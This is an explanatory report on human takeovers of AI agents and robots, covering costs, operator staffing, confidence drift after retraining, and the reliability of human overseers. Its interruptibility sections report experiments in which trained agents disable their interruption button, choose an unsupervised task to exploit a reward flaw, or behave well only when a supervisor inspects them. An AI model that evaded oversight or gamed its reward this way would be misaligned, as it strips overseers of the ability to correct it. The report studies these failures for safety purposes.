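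The study used three sets of tasks, HotpotQA (questions that take several Wikipedia searches to answer), TB-Dev (70 command-line tasks) and ALFWorld (household chores in a text simulator). The table shows the shortest takeovers that produced a student clearly better than the first student and at least as good as the best one trained only on full demonstrations.

| | HotpotQA | TB-Dev | ALFWorld |
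|---|---|---|---|
| Length of takeover | 2 steps | 3 steps | to the end |
| Gain over the first student | 1.6 points | 7.7 points | 4.0 points |
| Gain over the best demonstration-only student | 0.5 points | 5.4 points | 1.1 points |
| Saving in teacher cost against that student | 20% | 83% | 5% |

The 1.1-point gain on ALFWorld could be chance. Five-step takeovers there used 22% fewer teacher tokens than takeovers that ran to the end, but scored 1.8 points lower, which could also be chance. The five-step version therefore scored within a point of the best demonstration-only student while using about a quarter fewer teacher tokens.

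The 83% saving looks so large partly because extra demonstrations helped so little on the command-line tasks. The student solved 11.4% of the tasks after training on 1,520 full demonstrations and 13.6% after training on about 11,400, the best result from demonstrations alone. The student that learned from takeovers solved 19.1%, with only the first 1,520 demonstrations and 760 short takeovers from its teacher.

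On the command-line tasks, one-step takeovers left the student at 11.3%, no better than before. Extending them to three steps added only 11% to the total cost. Letting the teacher finish the task added much more cost, with little or no measurable benefit. On HotpotQA, takeovers of two or three steps scored within a tenth of a point of full continuations.

The researchers also tried calling the teacher only after the student had failed a task, then keeping only the continuations that succeeded. This lowered teacher cost by 30% on HotpotQA and 42% on ALFWorld. Accuracy on HotpotQA fell by half a point, but also cutting each continuation after its third step recovered most of the loss. They suspect the longest continuations come from a teacher that is struggling, which makes the late steps poor examples. Filtering for success without first checking whether the student had failed did not lower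 teacher cost, because the teacher had already done the work.

The study covers only one round of takeovers, and its confidence intervals reflect the choice of test tasks but not the variation between training runs. The best length also differed between tasks, and the researchers give no rule for choosing it in advance.

### From teacher models to paid people

Some of these findings depend on how takeovers work, so they should apply to people as well as models. A person who has spent a minute reading the agent's history should, like a model, take more than one step before leaving. A developer pays for a rejected takeover whether a person or a model performed it, so it is better to decide which runs to help before calling anyone. Once full demonstrations stop improving the agent, collecting more of them is a poor use of people's time.

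The percentages and the best lengths are much less likely to carry over. A model's prices for reading and writing are fixed, while a person may need two minutes to understand a screen and five seconds to fix the problem. A person who has to get used to a robot's controls may also fumble for the first few steps, as the operators in the *ROVE* experiments did. A three-step takeover could then contain only fumbling, whereas in this study the late steps were the suspect ones.

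Takeovers at work are also meant to get the task done, not only to provide training data. In the study, the teacher could stop after three steps and abandon the task because nobody needed the answer. But an expense claim has to reach the accounts department, so after a short takeover, either the agent must be able to finish the claim or the employee has to come back.

### How many robots one person can serve

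Companies pay operators for whole shifts, including the time between requests, so the cost of supervising each agent depends on how many agents an operator can cover. Baemin, a South Korean food-delivery service run by Woowa Brothers, began using delivery robots commercially in Seoul in February 2025. According to Edaily's *배민 로봇 딜리 상용화 2년, 배달 거리 늘고 시간 줄었다* (2026), each controller looked after two or three robots at first and now looks after more than 20. At an assumed labour cost of $20 an hour, that lowers the cost of supervision from about $8 per robot-hour to $1 or less.

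The fleet has only just over 20 robots, according to Lee (2026) in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help*, so one person may now be covering all of them. This doesn't show whether the ratio would hold in a larger fleet. Kim Byung-oh, the head of the company's robotics lab, told 전 (2026) in *2~3년뒤 로봇배달 대중화⋯라이더와 공존시대 연다* that the business should become profitable with 2,000 to 3,000 robots nationwide. At 20 robots per controller, that would take 100 to 150 controllers on duty at a time.

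The 99.2% in Lee's headline is a share of distance, not of deliveries. The robots cover more than 7,000 km a month, so about 56 km involve human help. At a walking pace of 5 km an hour, that is about 11 hours of driving a month for a service that operates 14 hours a day. The workload is larger than that, since a robot stuck against a kerb needs help without covering any distance. Even so, the company seems to pay its controllers mostly for being available.

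An operator can't be busy all the time, because robots would then wait too long for help. Suppose that each of 20 robots asks for help once an hour and that a takeover, including the switch, lasts 90 seconds. The operator is busy half the time. If requests arrive at random and takeovers vary widely in length, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait as roughly

wait = s · ρ / (1 − ρ),

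where s is the average length of a takeover and ρ is the share of time the operator is busy. With 20 robots, the wait is 90 seconds. With 32 robots, ρ is 0.8 and the wait is six minutes. Where the work can wait that long, as an expense claim can, one person can cover more agents.

A supervisor can cover more robots if requests for help are shorter or less frequent. Serve Robotics, which operates more than 2,000 robots in the United States, announced in December 2026 that a new model had reduced supervisors' interventions by a third in its early rollout, according to *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* (Rojas, 2026). If each intervention takes as long as before, one supervisor could cover 50 percent more robots.

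Robotaxi companies have even higher ratios, but their staff mostly do something other than take over. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts its remote staff at about 70 people on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per person, though not every car is on the road at once. With more than 400,000 rides a week, that is under two minutes of staff time per ride. These people answer requests from the car and give advice that its software can reject, which may be valuable data but isn't a demonstration. Waymo told the US Congress that they had never moved a car during normal road service, and that a few could at most prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

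How often robotaxis need help is not public. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) covers seven companies, all of which refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in. Tesla did say its staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 mph, which would count as a takeover. Without the number of help requests, the ratio of staff to cars can't show whether a company has good software, fast operators or long queues.

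### Hiring operators elsewhere

Remote work lets companies hire in other countries. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about half of Waymo's remote staff are in Arizona and Michigan and half are in the Philippines. The longer connection adds little time to a switch to a person. Waymo gives a typical one-way delay of 0.15 seconds from its American centres and 0.25 seconds from abroad, while a person needs seconds to understand a scene. The delay may still matter for safety.

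A robotics company can also use another company's operators instead of employing its own. Aktoria Robotics, a San Francisco startup founded in 2026, sells a service called "Human as API", in which trained operators take control of a customer's robot when its software gets stuck. It operates in the United States, India and Mexico. The company says customers save at least 50% compared with an in-house team, but International Business Times' *Robots Are Taking Over Some Human Jobs* (2026) notes that nobody has independently verified the figure.

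Recording takeovers adds little expense if the operators are already on duty. For full demonstrations, the company has to pay for a person and a robot that produce only data. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes one such operator, Fernando Flores, who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee. In *How to Train Your Robot*, Potter (2026) writes that expense is probably the biggest drawback of remote-controlled demonstrations and that, as he understands it, only a fraction of the recordings are useful for training. Takeovers concentrate the operator's time on situations the robot can't handle, but someone still has to check and sort the recordings, which costs extra.

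### Cheaper substitutes for a person

For tasks that a stronger model can already do, human takeovers cost far more than takeovers by that model. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* reports a HotpotQA experiment in which 3,000 one-step takeovers cost $0.67 in fees for the teacher model, or about a fiftieth of a cent each. If a person needed one minute for each takeover and cost $20 an hour, the same number would take 50 hours and cost $1,000, about 1,500 times as much.

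Reinforcement learning needs a way to check success but no teacher. In the same experiment, the student answered 50.4% of the test questions correctly after learning from the one-step takeovers. Running the student, paying the teacher and retraining cost about $7, equivalent to 0.37 hours on an eight-GPU machine at the study's rental price of $20 an hour. Two versions of reinforcement learning took 1.67 and 2.09 hours to pass the same accuracy, or about $33 and $42. Each ran only once, and both trained on a separate set of 4,096 questions.

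Reinforcement learning therefore cost 4.5 to 5.6 times as much as takeovers by a model. At the assumed wage, takeovers by people would have cost more than 20 times as much as reinforcement learning. This comparison assumes that people's answers would have taught the student as much as the model's did. Better answers would narrow the gap, but they would have to be far better to close it.

The researchers also tried on-policy distillation, where the teacher only scores the student's output. On 128 household tasks, three-step takeovers took 0.67 GPU-hours and gave a success rate of 77% in unfamiliar houses. Distillation never exceeded 73%, even after 9.9 GPU-hours. Much of that difference came from GPUs sitting idle while the student acted, and distillation used only about twice as much computation.

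Simulation makes all of these methods cheaper for robots, because practice doesn't tie up hardware and a failed attempt breaks nothing. It also lets software restart a run from any step, which the random takeovers in this study require. But developers have to build the simulator, and a policy that works there may fail with real cloth or a real door handle. Software agents can often practise in a test copy of the program they will use, which is much closer to real use than a robot simulator is.

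Paying a person is still worthwhile when the substitutes lack something the task needs. For example, a company's unwritten rule about meal deductions is not in any model's training data, and an automatic check can't reward the right deduction until someone who knows the rule writes it down.

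## What retraining does to the agent's requests for help

Retraining on takeovers changes when the agent asks for help as well as which errors it makes, because the new policy produces new confidence scores. Suppose an agent makes 50 errors in 1,000 steps. It asks for help on 30 of them, and a person takes over. It carries out the other 20, called silent errors, without asking. After the developers retrain the agent on the takeovers, its requests for help on real errors fall from 30 to 2. The table shows two possible explanations.

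| Per 1,000 steps | Before | After, if retraining fixes 28 flagged errors | After, if retraining only raises confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 50 | 22 | 50 |
| Requests for help on errors | 30 | 2 | 2 |
| Silent errors | 20 | 20 | 48 |
| Silent share of errors | 40% | 91% | 96% |

In both cases, requests for help on real errors fall by 93%. In the better case, people have 28 fewer errors to deal with, but the agent still carries out as many errors as before. In the worse case, it carries out more than twice as many. The log of requests is the same in both cases, so a falling request rate is weak evidence of safety.

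Further rounds of retraining may not help much, because the next round has only two takeovers to train on. The 20 silent errors could still decrease if what the agent learns on one form carries over to another, or increase if the new policy makes new ones elsewhere. With a fixed budget of requests, as in ThriftyDAgger, the request rate stays roughly constant and is even less informative.

A fall in requests can reflect real progress. Cai and colleagues designed their trigger, AIM, so that the agent asks for help less often as its actions approach the expert's. In situations where the expert would brake suddenly or turn sharply, they measured how often the agent would have done something else. This rate fell faster with AIM than with ThriftyDAgger or EnsembleDAgger, although AIM brought in the expert less often early in training. They could measure it only because their expert was a trained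 network, which can supply an action at every step, including steps where the agent didn't ask for help.

### Checks at random steps

When the expert is human, the practical substitute is to check a random sample of the steps the agent did not flag. In the better case above, about 2% of those steps are wrong. A person who reviews 100 of them will find two errors on average, but has a 13% chance of finding none. If n randomly chosen steps contain no errors, the developers can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n. They need about 300 reviews without an error to show the rate is under 1%, and about 3,000 to show it is under 0.1%.

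At 30 seconds per review and $20 an hour, 300 reviews take two and a half hours and cost $50, while 3,000 take 25 hours and cost $500. The developers have to pay this again after each retraining. Once an agent rarely asks for help, checking it can take more of people's time than helping it, since reviewing a tenth of all steps would mean 100 reviews for every two justified requests. Reviewing 1% of steps would cost a tenth as much but find only one silent error in every 5,000 steps.

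A reviewer can work through recordings in batches, whereas a random takeover yields a demonstration but interrupts an agent that is usually doing fine. With either method, the sample should cover many separate runs, since one wrong currency setting can cause errors throughout a batch of claims. Random checks often miss very rare errors, so it makes sense to check irreversible steps more often.

Uneven checking distorts the estimate unless each result gets the right weight. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* builds this correction into its range of predicted expert actions, which triggers a request when it gets too wide. Whenever the expert acts, the limit of the range changes by

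(γ / p) · (err − α).

Here err is 1 if the expert's action fell outside the range and 0 otherwise, α is the acceptable miss rate, γ sets the size of the adjustment, and p is the chance that the expert would act at that step. With α = 0.1, a miss at an unflagged step with p = 0.2 widens the range by 4.5γ, and a hit narrows it by 0.5γ. If the robot was certain to ask, p is 1 and the changes are 0.9γ and 0.1γ. The unflagged step counts five times as much because four similar steps went unchecked. If nobody ever checks unflagged steps, p is 0 for them and weighting can't make up for the missing data.

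In simulation, a programmed expert acted at a random 20% of steps and whenever the robot asked for help. When the expert's target location for a cup changed, its share of the steps rose to about 60%. With an ensemble's variance as the trigger for asking, the share stayed near 30%, even though the robot's predictions were now wrong. The two methods did about equally well when the robot's starting position changed instead. Random feedback can therefore make a trigger respond to a change it had missed, but the change in this test was in the expert, not in a retrained policy.

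### Confidence after retraining

Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers tends to make language models more confident, including when they are wrong. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, on maths problems in this way. On competition problems, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. A threshold of 0.85 would have been less than half a standard deviation below the average before training and about four below it afterwards, so an agent that asked for help when its confidence fell below 0.85 would have nearly stopped asking. The model also became more accurate, but not enough to justify the extra confidence, and a measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

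The reward itself encourages this. Suppose a model assigns one answer a 60% chance of being right and another 40%. If it picks each answer at those rates, it succeeds 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), compared with 60% if it always picks the first. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) also notes that such rewards encourage models to guess when they are uncertain. Ma and colleagues go further, stating that the best policy under this reward must put all its probability on one correct answer. That is too strong, because a policy that spreads its probability over several correct answers gets the same reward, although no part of the reward preserves doubt.

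The drift is avoidable. When Ma and colleagues rewarded the stated confidence separately from the answer, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.435 in the original model to 0.128, and accuracy matched that of ordinary reinforcement learning. However, *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that models leaned towards overconfidence or underconfidence depending on the confidence reward used.

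Ren, Zhang and colleagues tested whether confidence estimators trained on an agent's past runs still work after reinforcement learning in *Test-Time Confidence Adaptation Under RL-Induced Trajectory Shift* (October 2026). They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions using a search tool. The table shows how well six estimators, set up for the original model, ranked right answers above wrong ones (AUROC).

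| What the estimator relies on | Original model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of small disturbances inside the network | 0.745 | 0.491 |
| The network's intermediate predictions, version 1 | 0.773 | 0.559 |
| The network's intermediate predictions, version 2 | 0.741 | 0.567 |
| Structure of the whole run | 0.765 | 0.675 |
| Agreement with an earlier version of the model | 0.659 | 0.656 |
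| Whether the model has gathered enough information | 0.627 | 0.689 |

The four best estimators lost the most, and the first of them became no better than guessing. At an AUROC of 0.745, an alarm that fires on 10% of right answers catches roughly 59% of wrong ones, but at 0.491 it catches only about 8%.

To find the cause, Ren and colleagues kept the search results and final answers fixed and restored the original model's reasoning. This recovered 11% to 52% of the remaining loss for the three estimators that had lost the most. Changes in how the model reasons therefore explain only part of the problem.

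One signal, agreement between repeated answers, held up well after retraining. The researchers had the model write its final answer five times from the same reasoning and measured how often the answers agreed. Agreement predicted correctness with an AUROC of around 0.7 to 0.8 both before and after training. An estimator that included this signal averaged 0.704 on the retrained model, and adapting the estimator to the new runs added less than two points. Measuring agreement takes little compute, but it is again possible only at the end of a run.

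All this evidence comes from fairly small models that answer questions and were trained with reinforcement learning, not by copying people's actions in takeovers. It still shows that a trigger that worked before retraining may not work afterward, so developers need to test it again after every round.

Retraining might also make requests for help rarer. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studied when models abandon a familiar option that has begun to fail. Reinforcement learning moved their choices towards the best strategy, but only if they already switched options sometimes. If switching was rare in the original training data, reinforcement learning made it rarer. Similarly, an agent that almost never asks for help might ask even less often after retraining, though the paper did not test requests for help.

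### What theory proves about overrides

The drift described so far is a side effect, but a training method can also give an agent a reason to avoid takeovers or to invite them. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, give the example of a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors. These shutdowns reduce the average reward for outdoor work to at most 0.5 per attempt, so the robot learns to stay inside, although the outdoor work is more important.

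They treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy by another one, which also describes a takeover. An agent is *safely interruptible* if, despite interruptions during training, it learns to act as would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Whether it does depends on how the learning method looks ahead. Two standard methods estimate the value of an action from its reward r and the value Q of what comes next:

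- Q-learning uses r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), the value of the *best* action in the next situation.
- Sarsa uses r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that *actually happened* next.

Suppose r is 0, γ is 1, and a person takes over in the next situation. The agent's best action there is worth 10, but the person takes a cautious action worth 4. Q-learning values the step before the takeover at 10, as if nobody had stepped in. Sarsa values it at 4, so the agent learns to avoid situations that lead to takeovers. If the person's action is worth more than the agent's usual one, Sarsa gives the step before the takeover a higher value, and the agent may learn to invite help.

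Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa in general is not, though a version of Sarsa that looks ahead using an action drawn from the agent's own policy is. The proofs assume a finite number of situations and an agent that keeps trying every action in all of them. Orseau and Armstrong did not determine whether methods that adjust the policy directly are safely interruptible. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) lists one family of these, policy-gradient methods, as not safely interruptible without modification. Ma and colleagues used a policy-gradient method to train their language model.

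Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the analysis to overrides that depend on the agent's whole policy, as when a supervisor inspects the policy before letting the agent act. They distinguish between an agent avoiding overrides by steering towards situations with less supervision and an agent avoiding them by changing its behaviour so that the supervisor has no reason to step in.

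| What the method optimises | Example | Reason to steer away from supervision | Reason to adapt its behaviour to the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward, whatever causes it | Evolution strategies | Yes | Yes |
| Value if the best action comes next | Q-learning | No | No |
| Value if the agent's own action comes next | Modified Sarsa | No | No |
| Value of the action that actually comes next | Sarsa | Yes | No |

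In these models the person's decision to step in carries no information. In Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), *The Off-Switch Game*, it does. A robot wants to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. Its planned action has a value U to the person, which may be negative. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or wait and let the person decide. Its incentive to wait is

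Δ = E[value if the person decides] − max(E[U], 0).

Suppose an unusual expense claim is worth 10 if the person wants it and −20 if they don't. The table gives the expected value of acting at once and of asking.

| Chance that the person wants it | Act at once | Ask someone who never errs | Ask someone who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.5 |

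Asking a person who judges perfectly is never worse than acting, but the advantage shrinks to zero as the robot's doubt disappears, so a nearly certain robot does better by not asking if the person is fallible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that a robot certain of the person's wishes has reason to defer only if the person never chooses wrongly. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the results to any belief the robot might hold and any pattern of human error.

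Giving the robot extra doubt has a drawback, because the robot then does less useful work. In the original paper's simulations, the robot was most valuable when its doubt matched the evidence. The game also covers only a single decision. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) leaves repeated decisions, which make up a retraining loop, to future work.

### What trained agents did

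Langlois and Everitt trained agents on a small grid designed by Leike and colleagues. The agent must walk through a corridor where it has a 50% chance of being interrupted, which freezes it until the run ends. A frozen agent scores about −100, while one that reaches the goal scores 50 minus the number of steps it took. A button off the direct path disables the interruptions. As the theory predicts, Sarsa and evolution strategies learned to press the button, while Q-learning and the modified Sarsa did not. However, individual runs of the modified Sarsa sometimes switched between pressing the button and ignoring it.

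A second test offered a choice between a real task and a simulated one, both with a flaw the agent could exploit for extra reward. If the agent chose the real task, a supervisor first checked what its policy would do in the simulation, and aborted the run if the policy would exploit the flaw there. Each method gave the same result in all 100 training runs:

- Q-learning and the modified Sarsa tried to exploit the real task, and the supervisor stopped them every time.
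- Sarsa chose the simulated task, which had no supervisor, and exploited the flaw there.
- Evolution strategies behaved well in the simulation and exploited the flaw in the real task.

The last policy earned the most reward and was the hardest to catch. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning's failure is preferable because the supervisor can see that something is wrong with the reward. But ignoring overrides caused a problem in a third test. The methods that left the off switch alone also drank whisky that made their later actions random, because they treated this loss of control like an override.

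*Parenting* (2019) trained an agent on people's preferences in a similar grid, using 50 choices between short clips of its behaviour. This agent also never learned to press the button in 100 repetitions. According to the paper, an agent rewarded for speed would have learned to press it. These are all tiny artificial worlds, so the results are better evidence of how the methods work than of what a large model will do.

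### What remains conjecture for takeovers

None of these experiments took an agent through several rounds of human takeovers and then tested whether it had begun to avoid or invite them. The next table is therefore an inference from what each training method rewards.

| Training method | Likely effect on takeovers |
|---|---|
| Copying only the person's steps | No direct reason to avoid or invite them |
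| Q-learning on the task reward | Little reason either way, if the takeover is an override |
| Sarsa or policy gradient on the task reward | Avoid takeovers that lower the reward, invite those that raise it |
| A penalty for each takeover, as in RLIF | Avoid them |
| A bonus for the person's steps that also raises the value of earlier steps | Invite them |
| Task reward minus a cost for asking | Ask only when help seems worth the cost |

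*Adaptive Collaboration with Humans* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses the last method. Its language-model agents earn a reward for a correct answer and take a small penalty for deferring to an expert. In the experiments, strong language models played the expert. If a correct answer earns 1, the penalty is 0.1 and the expert is right 95% of the time, asking gives a higher expected reward whenever the agent's own chance of success is below 85%. The agents also train on the expert's answers, so they should need less help over time. They will ask at the right times only if their estimates of their own chances stay accurate as their ability changes.

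A learned request of this kind falls outside the proof for Q-learning. Langlois and Everitt point out that designers can treat an intervention either as an override or as part of the environment. If asking for help is one of the agent's own actions, the takeover is part of the environment's response, and Q-learning values it like any other result. The proof fits human-gated takeovers better. If the agent's confidence determines when a takeover happens, an agent trained with a method that maximises total reward could learn to keep its confidence high, because that prevents the override.

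Training an agent to copy human steps gives it less reason to steer towards or away from a takeover. The imitation loss depends only on how well the agent predicts the person's actions, not on what happens afterwards, so it doesn't reward the agent for either.

The choice of training data can reintroduce some reasons for the agent not to ask for help. If developers keep only runs that finished without a takeover, they favour behaviour that avoids takeovers, including errors that nobody noticed. If asking for help is one of the agent's actions, training it to copy the person also teaches it to act instead of asking in that situation, and it may do the same on similar forms where it is still wrong. Choosing between trained agents can have the same effect. A developer who trains five versions and keeps the one with the fewest requests is selecting for an agent that doesn't ask, even if all five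 learned only by copying people.

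## How far the person who takes over can be relied on

Most of the training methods above assume that the person who takes over will act better than the agent would have. That person arrives at one of the hardest moments of the task, so their usual performance is a poor guide to how well they will do. How well they need to do depends on the trigger. Let q be the share of requests in which the agent was about to make a mistake, and let h be the share in which the person acts correctly. If all mistakes are equally costly, takeovers reduce the number of mistakes only if

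h > 1 − q.

In the earlier worked example, an agent got 5 of 100 steps wrong and about 30% of its requests were justified. It would have acted correctly in the other 70%, so the person has to be right on more than 70% of requests to do better than the agent. A better agent needs a more reliable person. With the same trigger and one wrong step in 100, about 7% of requests are justified, so the person has to be right on more than 93% of them.

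### The operator as a backup

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes this problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to a human operator. The operator then has to handle rare, difficult cases without the routine work that used to provide practice for them.

Manual skill fades without use. When an experienced operator changes a setting, the process moves smoothly to its new level after a few adjustments. A beginner overshoots and corrects, so the process swings around the target. After a long period of only watching the machine, an experienced operator may overshoot too. Takeovers usually happen when something has gone wrong, which is when the operator needs more skill than usual.

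Knowledge fades as well, because people remember best what they use often. They also learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time depended on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack this experience. Similarly, an employee hired after the expense agent was installed might never have filed an ordinary claim, yet would have to take over the forms that the agent can't handle.

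An operator in control also keeps a mental picture of what the process is doing and what it will do next. In manually run plants, operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this picture. Anyone who has to act immediately after a takeover must act without it.

People can't be relied on to watch a machine all the time. Bainbridge, citing experiments from 1950, wrote that even highly motivated people can keep their attention on a display for at most about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making operators write down the readings doesn't guarantee attention, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

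*Ironies of Automation* is a short argument with no experiment of its own. Driving researchers have since measured parts of what it describes.

### Takeovers at the wheel

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all of them in driving simulators. It measured takeover time from the car's request, or from the appearance of the hazard, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. The average was 2.72 seconds, but averages under different conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from a study that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so a slow takeover can mean that drivers used the time they had.

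Takeover time depended heavily on what the driver was doing beforehand. Holding a phone or another device added 1.33 seconds on average. Closed eyes added 1.19 seconds, though few studies tested this. Age had no consistent effect.

A system designed for the average driver would fail many others. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles and found that takeover times typically had a long tail, with some drivers needing far longer than average.

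Drivers may also start to move the wheel before they understand the situation. Researchers often give distracted drivers 7 seconds' warning, but Liang and colleagues cite evidence that these drivers still understand the situation poorly. The studies Liang and colleagues reviewed recommended 5 to 15 seconds' warning. On average, the recommended warning left drivers 6 seconds after they had taken control, more than twice the average takeover time in those studies.

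Weaver and DeLucia (2020), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving*, examined how quickly and how well drivers took over in 51 experiments. Drivers who had been doing another task took over less well, particularly if that task made the same demands on them as driving. McDonald, Alambeigi and colleagues, in *Towards computational simulations of behavior during automated driving take-overs*, concluded that drivers taking over react much as they would in an emergency while driving manually, but later.

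How quickly a person can take in a new situation also seems to matter. In *Highly automated driving*, the most important factor in avoiding a collision during a takeover was working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a short time. Hand-eye coordination and driving experience came next.

These results support Bainbridge's point about missing context but provide little evidence about lost skill, because a simulator session is too short for anyone to forget how to drive. The evidence on attention is less consistent. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) report that some earlier studies of partly automated cars found an unsuitable level of mental workload, while others found about the same level as in manual driving.

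### Missing the mistakes of a computer agent

Someone watching a computer agent has to notice a mistake before correcting it. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied this with Magentic-UI, a system in which people can edit the agent's plan, approve its actions and take over its browser. They ran three studies with 12 participants each, all employees of a large technology company.

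In the first study, each participant ran three tasks at once and could step in at any time. The table shows how many completed attempts still ended with a wrong result.

| Task | Wrong results |
|---|---|
| Put a particular pizza in an online basket | 1 of 9 |
| List every tuna appetiser on a recipe site | 5 of 10 |
| Work out a family's savings from annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and used an estimate. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the official website but trusted it anyway. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the agent's log, which listed three added items, but the basket contained only two.

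The second study tested whether a summary would help people judge a finished run. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written explanation linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants saw each type of summary on different tasks, so the ranking is rough.

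Participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, or that they would have done it the same way. But a reasonable process can still contain a wrong step. For example, an expense agent could enter an amount in the wrong currency, and a summary of its steps would still look fine because it opened the right form, read the right receipt and filled in the fields in the right order.

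These were small studies with deliberately tricky tasks, so the error rates don't apply to everyday use. But the participants knew that checking was their job, and an employee with other work might check less carefully.

### Approvals and interruptions in a coding agent

For a long time, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code asked the user by default before running a command or changing a file. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

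Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so this rate alone shows little about how carefully users check them. The company therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. An automated check, which now reviews actions in place of the user, judged the same commands.

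| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the check caught 89%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped only six more commands than the check alone. The testers' catch rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

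Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers worked in a test environment, and developers protecting their own code might be more careful. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agreed that people who have to click "OK" every few steps won't do it safely, but pointed out that the check still missed 11% of the commands. Taking over should hold a person's attention better than approving commands does, because the person has to work out an action and perform it. The experiment is therefore better evidence about people who supervise an agent than about people who have already taken over.

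Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes real use of the same product in late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching for trouble.

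That is plausible, but there are other explanations. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, and unhappy users may have quit before reaching 750 sessions. Users who have turned off approvals also have no prompt to reject, so interrupting is their main way to stop a bad action. Anthropic's figures don't show how many mistakes users missed.

Few of these interruptions were takeovers. Only about 7% happened because the user wanted to do the next step themselves. In about 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. A language model assigned these reasons, so the percentages are approximate.

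### Whether oversight wears people down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that overseeing an agent weakens the abilities that oversight requires. People who delegate their work have fewer chances to look for evidence or question an answer. Beginners may never learn the task well enough to judge the agent's work.

The paper reports no new experiments. Some research it cites shows that experienced programmers treat an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it will do, and assume code is correct if it passes its tests. These shortcuts are signs of over-trust, but they don't show that the programmers have lost any skill. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which is a very indirect measure of skill. A more direct test would have people do the work without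 the agent before and after months of using it, and compare them with people who never used it.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent acts, so its user has to follow a plan while it is being carried out. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to adapt. The rise in interruptions among experienced Claude Code users partly supports the objection, since those users have not simply stopped paying attention.

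The most important point for retraining is that careless oversight can corrupt the training data. If developers count approvals as successes, an agent can learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people approve. Takeover data can have a similar problem, because Sirius and RLIF both treat robot steps that nobody interrupted as acceptable, including any mistakes that an inattentive supervisor missed. HG-DAgger avoids this by ignoring the robot's steps.

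### A person who arrives cold

Agent gating removes the need for constant watching, which people do badly. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers reacted 0.58 seconds faster on average when the car requested a takeover than when they had to notice the hazard themselves. In the three-robot study, people reported less mental demand when ThriftyDAgger called them than when they had to watch the robots throughout.

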